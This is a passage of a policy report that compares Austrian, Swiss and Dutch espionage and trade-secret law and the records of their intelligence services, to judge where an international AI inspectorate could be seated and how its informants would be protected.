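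Leichtfried defended the bill against its critics on the broadcaster ORF on 12 November, and Heute's *A bisserl absurd* (2026) took its headline, "a bit absurd", from the exchange. Changing the wording would answer the vagueness objection better than assurances from the present government, since later governments will apply the same law. The FPÖ says that real spies deserve severe punishment, and Spanring did not object to the plan to punish attacks on international organizations. The party objects mainly to the definition of detriment and the missing reference to a foreign power. The government could change both and still protect the organizations.

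The Greens, also in opposition, support that protection. In the party's *Schutz internationaler Organisationen vor Spionage längst überfällig* (2026), its foreign affairs spokeswoman, Meri Disoski, calls the current gap serious and says the government has taken up an initiative the Greens brought to parliament in the spring. She says Austria still lacks a comprehensive strategy against foreign influence. Her party held the justice ministry when the 2024 reform failed, so it shares some responsibility for the delay.

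Judges and prosecutors have raised a more practical problem, a shortage of staff. In June 2026 their union commented on a different bill, on classified information, and also asked for more posts, especially for the planned espionage law. Both professions already have many vacancies, according to GÖD's *Entwurf einer Novelle zum Informationssicherheitsgesetz (InfoSiG)* (2026). A union has an interest in more posts, but espionage cases do take a lot of work. Vindobona reported that the indictment of the former intelligence officer Egisto Ott alone is 172 pages long. Prosecutors have had so few open investigations under section 256 that a handful of new cases about organizations could double their workload under that section.

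## Swiss and Dutch espionage law, and the legal risk to informants

The Netherlands already has the kind of law that Austria is still debating. Since 15 May 2025, anyone who secretly works with a foreign state and knowingly endangers the security of an international organization has faced up to eight years in prison. Switzerland's espionage articles protect Switzerland, its people and its organizations and, in military matters, other states, but they do not name international organizations. Spying on an international body in Geneva is therefore probably espionage under Swiss law only if it also harms one of the parties the articles protect.

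The same kind of law can threaten the informants an AI inspectorate would depend on. An engineer who gives it internal files reveals company secrets to an outside body, and all three host states punish some disclosures of this kind. The risk is greatest in Switzerland, where a court in the 1970s convicted a manager who had given the European Commission evidence against his employer. Dutch law is the most lenient, provided the engineer reports to the inspectorate rather than to a government.

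### What Switzerland punishes

Article 272 of the Criminal Code covers political espionage, the gathering of political intelligence for a foreign state, party or other organization. The act must be "to the detriment of Switzerland or its citizens, inhabitants or organisations", as translated in droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937* (1937). The maximum sentence is normally three years in prison. In serious cases, such as when false reports endanger Swiss security, the minimum is one year and the maximum is the code's general limit of 20 years.

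Article 274 covers gathering military intelligence for a foreign state to Switzerland's detriment. According to droit-bilingue.ch, the maximum is the same three years, and courts may again go higher in serious cases. Article 301 covers gathering military intelligence on Swiss territory for one foreign state against another. It also carries up to three years, but with no higher penalty for serious cases. Article 273, on economic espionage, matters most to informants.

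Articles 272, 274 and 301 also punish anyone who recruits people for such work or makes it easier. A handler without immunity therefore commits a crime by recruiting a source, even if the source never delivers a document.

### Whether an organization in Geneva counts as a victim

The "organisations" in Article 272 are Switzerland's own, which most naturally means Swiss associations, companies and parties. An AI inspectorate would belong to its member states and have its own legal personality, wherever it had its seat.

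A prosecutor could try to get around this in two ways. First, many of the inspectorate's staff would live in Switzerland and so count as inhabitants, whom article 272 protects. A spy who collected compromising details about an inspector could therefore fall under the article, if a court regarded the details as political intelligence. Second, the prosecutor could argue that the spying damaged Switzerland's standing as a host. Austria's justice ministry made a similar argument in its 2024 decree. Swiss prosecutors investigated the spying on the 2015 Iran talks in Geneva, so they evidently thought it could break Swiss law, but they may have been thinking of hacking offences, which apply whoever the victim is.

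Article 301 gives the inspectorate some indirect protection. If an agent of one state, acting in Switzerland, obtained the inspectorate's plan for visiting another state's military computing site, the agent would have gathered military intelligence against the second state. Article 301 could then apply whether or not the inspectorate itself counts as a victim. The article could also protect a national delegation's military secrets, which the Austrian bill apparently would not. It probably wouldn't cover a plan to inspect a commercial data centre, because the offence, as given on droit-bilingue.ch, is limited to military intelligence.

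An inspectorate in Geneva should therefore assume that Swiss espionage law does not protect it as an organization. It could ask Switzerland for a statement of how prosecutors read article 272, though this would not bind the courts. Even with such a statement, prosecutors would need the government's permission to bring a case.

### What the Netherlands has punished since 2025

Dutch law used to focus on the betrayal of secrets. The *Memorie van toelichting*, the government's explanatory memorandum to the Tweede Kamer (the lower house of parliament), describes a case in which courts decided that NATO papers on reforming the alliance's intelligence work did not meet the legal test for a state secret. An employee who passed on confidential material that was not a state secret might still break a duty of secrecy, but an intermediary usually had no such duty. Bribery laws did not cover sources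 who acted out of conviction.

Article 98d, in the *Wet van 21 maart 2025 tot wijziging van het Wetboek van Strafrecht* (Staatsblad, 2025), closes much of this gap. A decree (Staatsblad, 2025) brought it into force on 15 May 2025. The offender must be secretly involved with a foreign state and either do something harmful on its behalf or give it information, an object or data. The information need not be secret.

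The act must also endanger one of the interests that the article lists:

- the security of the Netherlands, its allies or an international organization
- vital infrastructure
- the integrity and exclusivity of advanced technologies
- the safety of one or more people

The offender must know about the danger or consciously accept a considerable chance of it. Police and prosecutors wanted to weaken this requirement, but the Dutch bar association thought it was already easy to meet.

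Several of these interests apply to an AI inspectorate. The theft of a list of informants would endanger people as well as the organization. An inspected company's code or model weights could also be covered, since the memorandum names AI as an example of an advanced technology. It is less clear whether every leak would endanger the inspectorate's "security". The memorandum uses the word broadly, to include the functioning of the international legal order, but a court might see no danger in the loss of a routine budget paper.

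The Dutch definition of an international organization would suit a new body. In Eerste Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2024), the justice minister told the Senate that the term is not limited to a list and covers any cooperation between states that is based on international law and has common aims and at least one organ. He added that prosecutors would normally act only if the Netherlands hosts the organization or belongs to it. They can also prosecute Dutch nationals who spy abroad, and foreigners who do so if important Dutch interests are at stake. An inspector who sold documents during a mission to Asia could therefore face trial in the Netherlands.

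The minister's examples of harmful acts extend well beyond passing documents to sabotage, following or intimidating people, and giving unauthorized people access to a building or data. Preparation is also punishable, so police could arrest a courier who has not yet delivered a parcel containing a data carrier. As in Austria, a courier who could not have known that a foreign state was involved commits no offence.

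Persuading someone else to spy carries the same maximum sentence of eight years, even without a bribe or threat. The memorandum describes cases in which the other person goes on to spy, so a failed approach may count only as an attempt. The maximum rises to 12 years in wartime, or if the spying causes death or serious injury, which could happen if a government learned who had informed on it. The law in the Staatsblad also raises the maximum for hacking, bribery and breach of secrecy by a third when the offender acts for a foreign state.

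In Article 98d, "foreign power" means a state, so the article does not cover a company that spies for its own benefit. It does cover a company that acts as a front for a state, if the suspect knows or accepts that a state is behind it. The law does not distinguish between friendly and hostile states, so an inspectorate with American and Chinese members would have the same protection against spying by either country.

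### Dutch prosecutions so far

The government expected few cases. An investigation will usually start with an official report from the AIVD or the MIVD, and these services may withhold what they know to protect a source or keep watching a suspect. Immunity will stop other cases. The minister told the Senate that the Netherlands could still expel spies but could declare only embassy and consular staff *personae non gratae*. If he meant to exclude missions to international organizations, Dutch powers against their staff are weaker than the OPCW agreement suggests, but he was speaking generally and did not discuss that agreement.

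Article 98d may first be tested in the case of two 17-year-olds whom Dutch police arrested in September 2025 on suspicion of working for Russia. In The Hague, one of them had reportedly carried a wifi detector past Europol, Eurojust (the EU's agency for judicial cooperation) and the Canadian embassy. A court would have to decide whether scouting a building's networks is enough to endanger the organization inside. The Irish Times' *Teenagers enlisted as agents of mayhem by Russia and Iran* (2026) describes the use of minors as a new twist in both Russia's and Iran's methods.

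A better-known case is the trial of an expert at the national counterterrorism coordinator's office, whom prosecutors accuse of spying for Morocco. Members of parliament asked the government about the trial in Tweede Kamer (2026). The case will not settle how courts read article 98d, because police arrested him in 2023, before the new offence existed. The justice minister must report to parliament by May 2028 on how the law works in practice.

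### The three states compared

| | Austria | Switzerland | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is spying on a guest organization a crime in itself? | No, but the 2026 bill would make it one | Probably not | Yes, if it is for a foreign state and endangers the organization's security |
| Maximum penalty | Five years if it harms Austria (section 256), two for military intelligence (section 319) | Three years, more in serious cases under articles 272 and 274 | Eight years, or 12 in wartime or if it causes death or serious injury |
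| Is recruitment alone punishable? | Not as a separate offence | Yes | Yes, if the recruit then acts; otherwise perhaps as an attempt |
| Prosecutions found | Three convictions under section 256 between 2002 and May 2023 | A Russian sentenced to six months in 2020, in a case not about an organization | Two teenagers arrested in 2025 after one carried a wifi device past Europol |

Dutch law, as written, gives an inspectorate the strongest protection. The Austrian bill would give nearly as much, and might go further by also covering private spies. Switzerland has the clearest ban on recruitment, but it may not apply when the target is an organization.

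### How an informant could break the law

Some proposals for AI agreements depend on insiders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training AI models with more than 10^24 calculations (FLOP). Monitoring chips would reveal many violations, but the agreement would also restrict research, which leaves fewer physical traces, so the proposal relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research. It acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information.

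In this example, an engineer works at an AI company's office in the host state and discovers a secret training run above the limit. The engineer, who is allowed to see the training logs, copies them and sends them to the inspectorate through an encrypted messenger. The logs prove the violation, but they also show how the company trains its models. The company would call them trade secrets, and the engineer's contract forbids sharing them.

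### Geneva: making a secret available to a foreign body

Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code punishes anyone who makes a manufacturing or business secret available to a foreign official agency, a foreign organization, a foreign private company or their agents. Obtaining a secret for that purpose is also an offence. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and serious cases carry a minimum of one year. The article does not require payment or an intention to harm Switzerland.

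Stanley Adams, a manager at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche in Basel, told the European Commission in 1973 that his employer was restricting competition in the vitamin market. The Commission later fined Roche. Swiss police arrested Adams at the end of 1974, and a Basel court gave him a suspended one-year sentence for economic espionage. In 1985 the European Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half his losses, because it had failed to warn him that Roche wanted its informant prosecuted.

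The engineer would be in a similar position but have better arguments. The Commission was in Brussels, and Switzerland did not belong to the European Community. A court might not regard an inspectorate in Geneva as "foreign", because it would be in Switzerland and Switzerland would presumably have signed the agreement. The court might also decide that a company has no legitimate interest in hiding a training run that the agreement bans. That argument would be weaker for the parts of the logs that reveal lawful training methods, and the engineer could reduce the risk by removing those parts.

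A prosecution might go ahead even if the company forgave the engineer. WIPO's *Swiss Criminal Code of December 21, 1937* (2012) lists two provisions on business secrets, articles 162 and 273. Article 162, on breach of secrecy, requires a complaint from the injured party, but article 273 does not because it also protects the Swiss economy. For the same reason, courts require the secret to have a sufficient link to Switzerland. A Swiss company's training method would have one, but the secrets of an American developer with a small office in Zurich might not.

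Travelling abroad to hand over the logs would not help an informant, because the Swiss code's rule on offences against the state committed abroad covers article 273 (UNODC, *Swiss Criminal Code*, 2020). Choosing Vienna or The Hague as the seat would therefore not protect informants in Switzerland. It would leave an engineer who reported from a Swiss company worse off than a seat in Geneva would, because the inspectorate would more clearly be a foreign body.

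The engineer's best defence would be a Swiss law allowing reports to the inspectorate, since the criminal code exempts acts that the law permits. Without such a law, the engineer could plead necessity, but only if there was an immediate danger that nobody could avert in another way. The imminent release of a dangerous model might qualify, but a training run that ended months ago probably would not.

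### Vienna: disclosing a secret for use abroad

Austrian lawmakers considered the Swiss offence as a model in 1965, but section 124 of Austria's criminal code depends on where someone will use the secret rather than who receives it. It applies to anyone who spies out a business secret, or discloses one they have a duty to keep, so that someone can exploit, use or otherwise evaluate it abroad. The penalty has been six months to five years in prison since September 2023, according to JUSLINE's *§ 124 StGB Auskundschaftung eines Geschäfts- oder Betriebsgeheimnisses zugunsten des Auslands*.

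In OGH (2009), Austria's Supreme Court held that "abroad" means anywhere outside Austrian territory, including other EU states. It rejected a legal commentator's contrary view and found that the EU's common market does not rule out punishment. The rulings came from a case that began in Innsbruck, so section 124 has been applied in practice.

An office in Vienna is on Austrian territory even if Austrian police may not enter it. If the inspectorate only analysed the logs there, the engineer would have a strong defence. But inspectors might send the logs to a laboratory in another country, or show them to member states before ordering an inspection. Prosecutors could then argue that the engineer had expected someone to evaluate the secrets abroad. The inspectorate could reduce this risk by keeping such files in Vienna. If the seat were in Geneva or The Hague, an informant in Austria would be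 at much greater legal risk, because the inspectorate would almost inevitably use the secrets abroad.

The text of section 124 contains no public-interest exception. Section 122 has one for disclosures justified by a public or legitimate private interest, according to JUSLINE's *§ 122 StGB Verletzung eines Geschäfts- oder Betriebsgeheimnisses*. But section 122 covers people who learn secrets through official supervision or inspection, so its exception is more likely to help an inspector than an employee. A court might conclude that parliament deliberately left the exception out of section 124. The defence could reply that section 124 aims to prevent economic treason against Austria, and that reporting a treaty violation is not economic treason.

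Section 123, on spying out business secrets, is less of a threat because the engineer already had access to the logs. Prosecutors also need the injured party's authorization, according to JUSLINE's *§ 123 StGB Auskundschaftung eines Geschäfts- oder Betriebsgeheimnisses*. Section 124 has no such condition.

Military sites raise a different problem, because section 319 also applies to military intelligence services that work for an intergovernmental body. A hostile reader of the law could argue that an inspectorate was running such a service if it secretly collected information about army computing centres. Austria's consent to the agreement would be a good answer, but the agreement should explicitly rule out that reading.

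### The Hague: the inspectorate is not a foreign power

Article 98d should not apply to an engineer who reports to the inspectorate in The Hague, because the inspectorate is not a state. The main risk is article 273 of the Dutch code, which is unrelated to the Swiss article 273. Under the Dutch article, employees who deliberately reveal confidential details about their company face up to six months in prison. Prosecutors can act only if the company's management complains, and the article exempts anyone who could assume in good faith that the public interest required the disclosure.

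That exemption fits the engineer's case well. Evidence of a banned training run is clearly a matter of public interest, and the exemption protects an engineer who acted in good faith but turns out to be wrong. A court might still ask why the engineer needed to hand over complete logs when an extract would have been enough.

Article 98d could apply if the logs went to a foreign government. Scher and colleagues propose an executive council that would initially consist of the United States and China, and they want the agreement to support both countries' independent verification. If the engineer secretly reported to a Chinese verification team instead of the inspectorate, a foreign power would be involved. In Eerste Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het tweede verslag* (2025), the minister gave the similar example of a high-tech company employee who secretly gives unique technical information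 to a foreign intelligence service. The information need not be a state secret, and the employee need not receive money.

Even an engineer's report to the inspectorate could raise a question under article 98d, which covers supplying information to a state indirectly. Prosecutors would have to show that the engineer was secretly involved with the state and at least accepted that it would receive the logs. Merely knowing that member states sit on the inspectorate's board should not be enough, but no court has ruled on this because the inspectorate does not exist.

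The engineer's precautions could be taken as evidence of intent. The minister listed encrypted messages, code words and attempts to conceal contacts as possible evidence, and an informant who fears dismissal has good reasons to use all three. Journalists normally fall outside article 98d because they do not intend to endanger the interests it protects. The engineer could make the same argument, but the government's assurance about journalists does not mention people who report to international inspectors.

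### Whistleblower laws

The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers binds Austria and the Netherlands. It protects people from liability for revealing secrets when they report certain breaches of EU law and reasonably believe that the disclosure is necessary. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of that act. But a training run that broke an international agreement might not break EU law. The directive also mainly protects reports made through the employer, a national authority or an EU body, which would not include an international inspectorate.

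An engineer in Vienna or The Hague could report to a national authority first and let it inform the inspectorate. This would be legally safer but slower, and officials of the host state would learn the engineer's name. It would be a poor route if the government itself had approved the training run. Switzerland is not bound by the EU's whistleblower directive, and its parliament rejected a bill on whistleblowing in 2020.

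## Judging whether a host can protect its guests

Laws, audits, court judgments and expulsions give outsiders some idea of how well a security service works. On this evidence the Netherlands has the best record of the three states, because its services stopped two operations against organizations in The Hague before they did damage. Austria has the clearest legal duty to protect its guests and has become stricter with suspected spies since 2025. However, in May 2026 a Vienna court convicted a former officer of its domestic service of spying for Russia, and both sides have appealed. Two partner services threatened to stop working with Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service (FIS) over a suspected flow of data to Russia. Switzerland also did not join the wave of expulsions in 2022.

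Five tests lead to this ranking.

| Test | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | A law makes a particular service responsible for international organizations | Only the headquarters agreement mentions protection |
| Staff and powers | Counterespionage staff grow with the threat | Unfilled posts and heavy overtime |
| Refusals and expulsions | The host turns suspects away before they arrive | Known suspects stay for years |
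| Integrity | The service finds its own leaks and tightens its controls | Others find the leaks, and the controls stay the same |
| Partners' trust | Joint operations with foreign services | Partners threaten to stop sharing |

### A legal duty to protect organizations

A headquarters agreement obliges the host to protect the organization's building but usually does not say which authority should look for spies. National law can name one. Under Austrian law, the DSN's tasks include protecting representatives of international organizations as far as international law requires, according to Rechnungshof Österreich, the court of audit. An AI inspectorate in Vienna would therefore know which service to call, and the DSN could justify spending time on the inspectorate even when Austria itself was not a target.

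The Austrian wording covers representatives, which most naturally means people, so it supports giving a threatened inspector a bodyguard more clearly than searching the inspectorate's offices for a mole. The duty also does not guarantee a trial under today's espionage law.

Dutch law gives the AIVD six tasks, including investigating threats, promoting security measures and writing risk analyses, but none of them mentions international organizations. However, the AIVD's annual report for 2025 lists the international legal order among the country's six national security interests, and an attack on the International Criminal Court would affect that interest. A directive from Dutch ministers, which runs until the end of 2026, sets out which countries and subjects the services investigate. Its contents are secret, so outsiders cannot check how much priority the organizations in The Hague receive.

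In Switzerland, the federal police arrange protection for the people and buildings that the country must protect under international law, Geneva's cantonal police provide much of that protection on the ground, and the FIS looks for foreign spies. An inspectorate there would need good contacts with all three.

Austria does best on this test, but the test predicts little about how well a host protects its guests. The Dutch services protected the OPCW and the International Criminal Court without an explicit clause. Austria has such a clause, yet the Russian antennas in Vienna stayed in place during the years in which the DSN warned about them.

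### Staff and powers

The Austrian court of audit published an unusually detailed record of counterespionage staff at the interior ministry. It covers the DSN and its predecessor, the BVT, with figures indexed to 2017 = 100. Staff figures are for 1 January, and overtime figures are for payments over the whole year.

| Index (2017 = 100) | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
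| Counterespionage staff | 133 | 133 | 120 | 111 | 158 | 180 | 207 |
| Overtime payments | 136 | 129 | 157 | 229 | 293 | 373 | – |

Austria thus had hardly more counter-intelligence staff in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, than five years earlier. Staff numbers then almost doubled in three years. Overtime payments rose even faster, partly because of pay rises but probably also because the workload grew faster than the staff. In early 2025 the government had still not fully met the DSN's requests for more people.

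The index does not show how many people the team has. A team that grew from 20 to 41 would look almost the same as one that grew from 100 to 207, so nobody can compare its size with that of the Swiss FIS, which has 450 staff. The number of people the team might have to consider is public, though. According to the court of audit, embassies, consulates and missions in Austria had about 2,500 accredited staff in March 2025, and the international organizations had another 5,700.

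The army's Abwehramt also doubled its counterespionage staff, mostly through a reorganization in 2022. This would help an AI inspectorate only indirectly, since the office protects the armed forces.

A service also needs powers to watch suspects and to warn others about them. Austria gained the power to monitor messenger services only in 2025, while the Dutch and Swiss services could already use intrusive methods with outside approval. The Dutch government is revising the law that governs its services, and the AIVD says it can work more closely with companies only if the law allows it. The revision matters to an inspectorate because a spy seeking its secrets could also look for them at the AI companies it inspects.

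The AIVD's output is easier to measure than its resources. In 2025 it sent prosecutors and other authorities 93 official reports, 20 more than in 2024. A report of this kind kept the false intern out of the country in 2022, but many of the 93 had nothing to do with spies. The service reported on 19 people over jihadism, 14 over anti-government extremism and eight over right-wing extremist violence. The total therefore shows that the service is active, but not necessarily that its counterespionage team is strong.

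The AIVD also helped protect the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025. It carried out security checks and, with the national cyber security centre, issued ten advisories about methods that state hackers often use. This experience would be useful to an inspectorate, but a two-day summit attended by heads of government gets more attention than any permanent organization can expect.

### Willingness to refuse and expel

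Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, reported the 63 visa refusals and eight expulsions in November 2026. According to ABC News, they cover the period since she took office in March 2025, or about three refusals a month. Three of the eight expelled Russians left in spring 2026 over the antennas and four left in October, so one expulsion was a separate case.

Refusing a visa is usually better than expelling an officer, because the officer never meets a source and the host does not have to follow anyone or explain itself in public. The 63 refusals therefore probably did more for the organizations in Vienna than the eight expulsions. But the refusals are harder to interpret, because the minister did not say how many diplomats had applied, which countries they came from or how many of them Austria suspected of spying. She was also presenting her own record as evidence that Austria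 was "no longer looking away".

Austria's screening process has a weak point. According to the court of audit, the foreign ministry consults the intelligence services about every proposed ambassador to Austria and every military attaché, but it consults them only in some cases before issuing visas to other staff. Intelligence officers often hold less prominent posts, such as second secretary or technician. A host that wanted to find them would check every applicant from the states that spy most.

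Some suspects also remain in the country. Vindobona's *Espionage Alert in Vienna* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Austrian defence ministry warned all members of the armed forces, including the militia, about 21 suspected Russian agents. Austria expelled four diplomats two months later. Even if all four were on the list, 17 people could have kept their posts. This need not be a sign of weakness, since a security service may prefer watching a known officer to waiting for an unknown replacement. But a guest organization cannot tell whether its host is doing this or simply tolerating the suspects.

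The Netherlands acted earlier and on a larger scale. In March 2022 it expelled 17 Russians accredited as diplomats, whom it described as intelligence officers, more than twice as many in one day as Austria expelled in the 20 months to November 2026. Moscow expelled 15 Dutch diplomats in return, so the Dutch government was willing to accept retaliation. In 2023, after Moscow had repeatedly tried to send new intelligence officers, the Netherlands limited the number of Russian diplomats, which makes it harder for Moscow to replace those expelled.

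Switzerland expelled no Russian diplomats in that wave because it wanted to keep diplomatic channels open, and Geneva depends on being a place where enemies can meet. The number of accredited Russians there has stayed stable, but Switzerland may have refused some candidates without outsiders seeing it, because Moscow can propose someone else after each refusal.

A host can also be too strict. An inspectorate's members would want to choose their own delegates, and a government whose candidates were refused several times might accuse the host of using security as a pretext to weaken its delegation. The best sign is therefore that a host has refused many candidates but has drawn few complaints from member states about being kept out of an organization's work.

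### The service's own integrity: Austria

On 28 February 2018, police searched the offices of the BVT and the homes of several officials, and took away large amounts of data. Prosecutors were investigating misconduct alleged in an anonymous dossier. A higher court in Vienna later ruled most of the searches unlawful. The raid alarmed foreign services because they could not be sure who had seen the material they had shared with Austria.

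Prosecutors now allege that two insiders, former BVT chief inspector Egisto Ott and his superior Martin Weiss, were behind the dossier that set off the raid (Lindorfer, *Causa BVT*, 2026). The charges, filed in July 2026, concern 26 pages listing the names and duties of interior ministry staff, which Ott allegedly mailed to a journalist in summer 2017 (News.at, *Weitere Anklage gegen Egisto Ott*, 2026). The package also contained a claim that a BVT official had given blank North Korean passports to South Korean intelligence. No court has yet ruled on the charges, and Weiss lives in Dubai, out of the prosecutors' reach.

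The DSN replaced the BVT in December 2021. According to a paper from the Bundeskanzleramt, the federal chancellery, the law behind the change separated the police work of protecting the state from intelligence work, and the government promised more parliamentary control and international standards for recruitment, training and security. Separation can reassure partners because fewer people see their reports and the police are less likely to use them in a criminal case. Since late 2023 an independent commission has also monitored the service's structure. Parliament elects its five members by a two-thirds majority, so a government with a narrow majority cannot fill the commission with its own supporters.

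DSN staff now go through a more thorough check than their predecessors did, including an interview about the information they have declared. Administrative staff elsewhere in the interior ministry do not need this check, even if their work gives them a detailed view of the DSN. The court of audit recommended extending the check to them by law, since a foreign service could use personnel files to work out whom to approach.

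Contractors were another weak point. According to the Rechnungshof (2026), the interior ministry hired a company in October 2021 to work on a high-security network for the future DSN, at a total cost of €1.25 million. The following June, a German media company reported that the contractor had links to a former manager of a German payments firm and possibly, through him, to Russia. The Abwehramt had cleared the contractor in February 2021 using information that the people it checked had supplied about themselves. It had no legal power to use intelligence for the check. The DSN dropped the plan to let outside companies build the network, but neither it nor the ministry examined whether the contractor's other government projects were at risk.

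On 20 May 2026 a court in Vienna found Ott guilty of spying to Austria's detriment, misuse of office, bribery and other offences, and sentenced him to four years and one month in prison. Murphy (2026), in *Austrian former domestic intelligence officer spied for Russia, court finds*, gives the main findings:

- Ott searched police and other databases without authorization to locate people whom Moscow was looking for, including the former Russian intelligence officer Dmitry Senin.
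- He supplied a laptop with hardware that EU governments use for secure communications, in exchange for €20,000.
- He supplied three work phones that had belonged to members of the interior minister's private office.

The phones went to the network of Jan Marsalek, the fugitive former chief operating officer of the payments firm Wirecard and a suspected Russian agent. Prosecutors also said that Ott gave Marsalek the Vienna address of the investigative journalist Christo Grozev, and that Marsalek then arranged a break-in there. Murphy reports this as the prosecutors' account, not as a court finding.

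Ott denied the charges and said that a superior had ordered the search for Senin after an allied Western service expressed interest in recruiting him. Brussels Signal's *Former Austrian intelligence officer convicted of spying for Russia* (2026) reports that the court acquitted Ott on some lesser charges. By mid-July Ott had appealed against the verdict and the sentence, and prosecutors against the length of the sentence, so the judgment was not final.

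Austria took a long time to stop him. The indictment went back to 2015, but police first detained him in 2021. Members of parliament wrote in a 2024 motion, published by Parlament Österreich, that he had allegedly kept his access to sensitive information after his release and passed it to Russia. When a Vienna court freed him from a second period of custody in June 2024, it saw no sign that he had committed offences after the first, according to ABC News' *Austrian court frees a former intelligence officer*. The indictment, however, covered the years up to 2022.

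An AI inspectorate should pay particular attention to the database searches. The foreign ministry gives the DSN data on employees of international organizations on request, and police registers list home addresses. An officer like Ott could therefore find an inspector's home without approaching the inspectorate. The inspectorate could ask its host to record every search for its staff and to let someone outside the service review the records.

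The conviction counts both for and against Austria. An officer sold secrets for years, but prosecutors took a politically embarrassing case to trial and won it at first instance. Most of the period in the indictment predates the DSN, so it would be unfair to blame the DSN for everything. The audit cannot show whether the DSN is now secure, because the auditors did not examine intelligence operations and could not judge how well the controls work.

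### The service's own integrity: Switzerland and the Netherlands

In Switzerland, the FIS's cyber team, which investigated hacking attacks, worked closely with the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky between 2015 and 2020. Swissinfo's *The Russia affair in the Swiss secret service* describes a secret 2021 FIS report on the team. The team ran its own computers and worked largely apart from the rest of the service. Its head, whom Swissinfo calls W., had nine contacts at Kaspersky and wrote to them from a private email address.

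Some of the cooperation was ordinary. Companies such as Kaspersky see attacks all over the world, and the FIS had a contract to buy data from Kaspersky. But the team also gave information to private companies in the hope of getting something useful in return later. In one chat, W. asked a colleague to collect data unrelated to a known attack as a present for a company. Even samples of malicious software can help an attacker, because they show which of its tools the defenders have found.

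A friendly service made a much more serious accusation, that an FIS employee had passed classified information to the GRU through Kaspersky, including details about Russian officers who had been in The Hague in March 2018. If this is true, a leak in Bern could have damaged the work against the Russian team that targeted the OPCW. The FIS could not establish which data its own team had given to Kaspersky. W. says the allegations are invented, and Kaspersky denies improper ties to any government. In mid-2025 there was no criminal investigation into the FIS team's work in those years.

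The FIS may never be able to establish the facts. W. took his laptop when he left, and his former team overwrote it several times after he returned it in March 2021. The federal police received other phones and laptops from the team, but nobody analysed them systematically.

The FIS says it reorganized the cyber division in 2021 and added checks. But in an investigation completed in February 2024, AB-ND, the independent authority that supervises Swiss intelligence, was surprised to find no new checks on the cyber team. There was also still no rule requiring a second person to approve sensitive steps. The FIS reorganized the whole service in March 2024, and in January 2025 it gave AB-ND a plausible account of how it was managing the division better. The defence minister, Martin Pfister, then ordered another external inquiry, partly to find out who had destroyed the data.

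The Swiss affair is less certain than the Austrian one because no court has tested the evidence. The slow response is better documented because the service's own supervisor described it in its findings. An inspectorate in Geneva would have particular reason to worry about informal exchanges with security companies, because it would probably report hacking attempts to the FIS and the samples might contain information about its own network. It could ask in advance which companies would see them.

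The Dutch services have also had leaks. In 2005 a court convicted an interpreter at the AIVD of passing secret information to Islamist extremists whom the service was investigating. The expert on trial over alleged spying for Morocco worked for the national counterterrorism coordinator, whose office receives intelligence from the AIVD, so a leak there can expose the AIVD's work. An inspectorate that gave the Dutch services the name of an informant would have to trust every office that received their reports.

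No Dutch intelligence officer has been convicted of working for Russia in recent years. This is mildly reassuring, but moles can go undetected for a long time. Austria looked cleaner in 2016 than it does now, even though Ott, if the indictment is right, was already working for Russia.

### The trust of partner services

Foreign services often detect an operation before the host does, so a host that they distrust will miss warnings. According to the AIVD, Dutch law requires it to assess a partner service's democratic control, respect for human rights, reliability, legal powers, technical abilities and protection of data. Someone choosing a seat could judge a host service by the same criteria, and could find some evidence on most of them in laws, court rulings and oversight reports.

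Austria's partners reportedly shared less with the BVT after the 2018 raid. In its programme for 2020 to 2024, the government aimed to restore the trust of partner services and the public, but it is unclear how far it has succeeded. According to the 2024 parliamentary motion, police arrested Ott after tips from foreign services. This suggests that those services still trusted some people in Vienna enough to warn them, but also that Austria needed help to find a spy in its own ranks.

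In September 2018, the Swiss service received its first warning about data flowing to Kaspersky. Two important Western services repeated their complaints over the next two years and finally threatened to end cooperation if W. stayed. He stopped working at the office in December 2020 and then left the service. The delay was a bad sign, because Switzerland acted only after its partners threatened to end a relationship it needed.

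Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service, told Swiss journalists that partners in such cases often keep up formal contacts but stop sharing anything of value. Membership of a European intelligence group or a friendly joint photograph would therefore be poor evidence that a host receives good warnings.

Joint operations, like the one against the GRU team in 2018, are better evidence. In 2025 the two Dutch services and Germany's foreign intelligence service jointly disclosed that Russia was using chemical weapons more intensively in Ukraine. The AIVD also more than doubled its contributions to the EU's joint intelligence analysis and sent more liaison officers abroad. These figures cover only what the AIVD gives, but it says that it watches the balance between what it gives and what it receives, so a service that gives more can probably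 expect more in return.

Western services' trust in a host would not reassure every member of an AI inspectorate. China might worry that the AIVD would pass what it learned about Chinese inspectors to Washington, and might see a host that the American services trusted less as safer. An inspectorate that included both China and the United States would need a host that receives warnings from many sides, and none of the three states has publicly shown that it receives them from China.

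### Why counting exposed cases can mislead

The number of known espionage cases in a city depends on how many operations take place there, what share of them the security service detects and what share of those the government makes public. A high number may therefore mean that the service is strong or that the city attracts many spies, while a low number may mean a weak service or little spying.

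In this example, one city faces 40 operations a year and its service detects a tenth of them. Another city faces five and its service detects four-fifths. Both services detect four. If the first government publishes all of its cases and the second publishes only half, the second service will look half as good as the first, although it missed one operation and the first missed 36.

Outsiders do not know how many operations take place, so they cannot correct the count of known cases. The circumstances of each case are more informative, especially who noticed the operation and how long the host took to act.

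| Case | Who noticed | When the host acted |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers beside the OPCW | Dutch service, with foreign help | Before they broke in |
| False intern at the International Criminal Court | Dutch service, by unknown means | Before his first day |
| Antennas in Vienna | Austrian service | After years of warnings |
| Egisto Ott | Foreign services, before the 2024 arrest | First detention six years after the alleged start |
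| FIS data and Kaspersky | Foreign services | More than two years after the first warning |

The Dutch look best in the table, but it compares different kinds of case. Finding a traitor among colleagues is harder than stopping a stranger at the border. The Dutch government also chose to publish its two successes, and had less reason to publish any operation it discovered too late.

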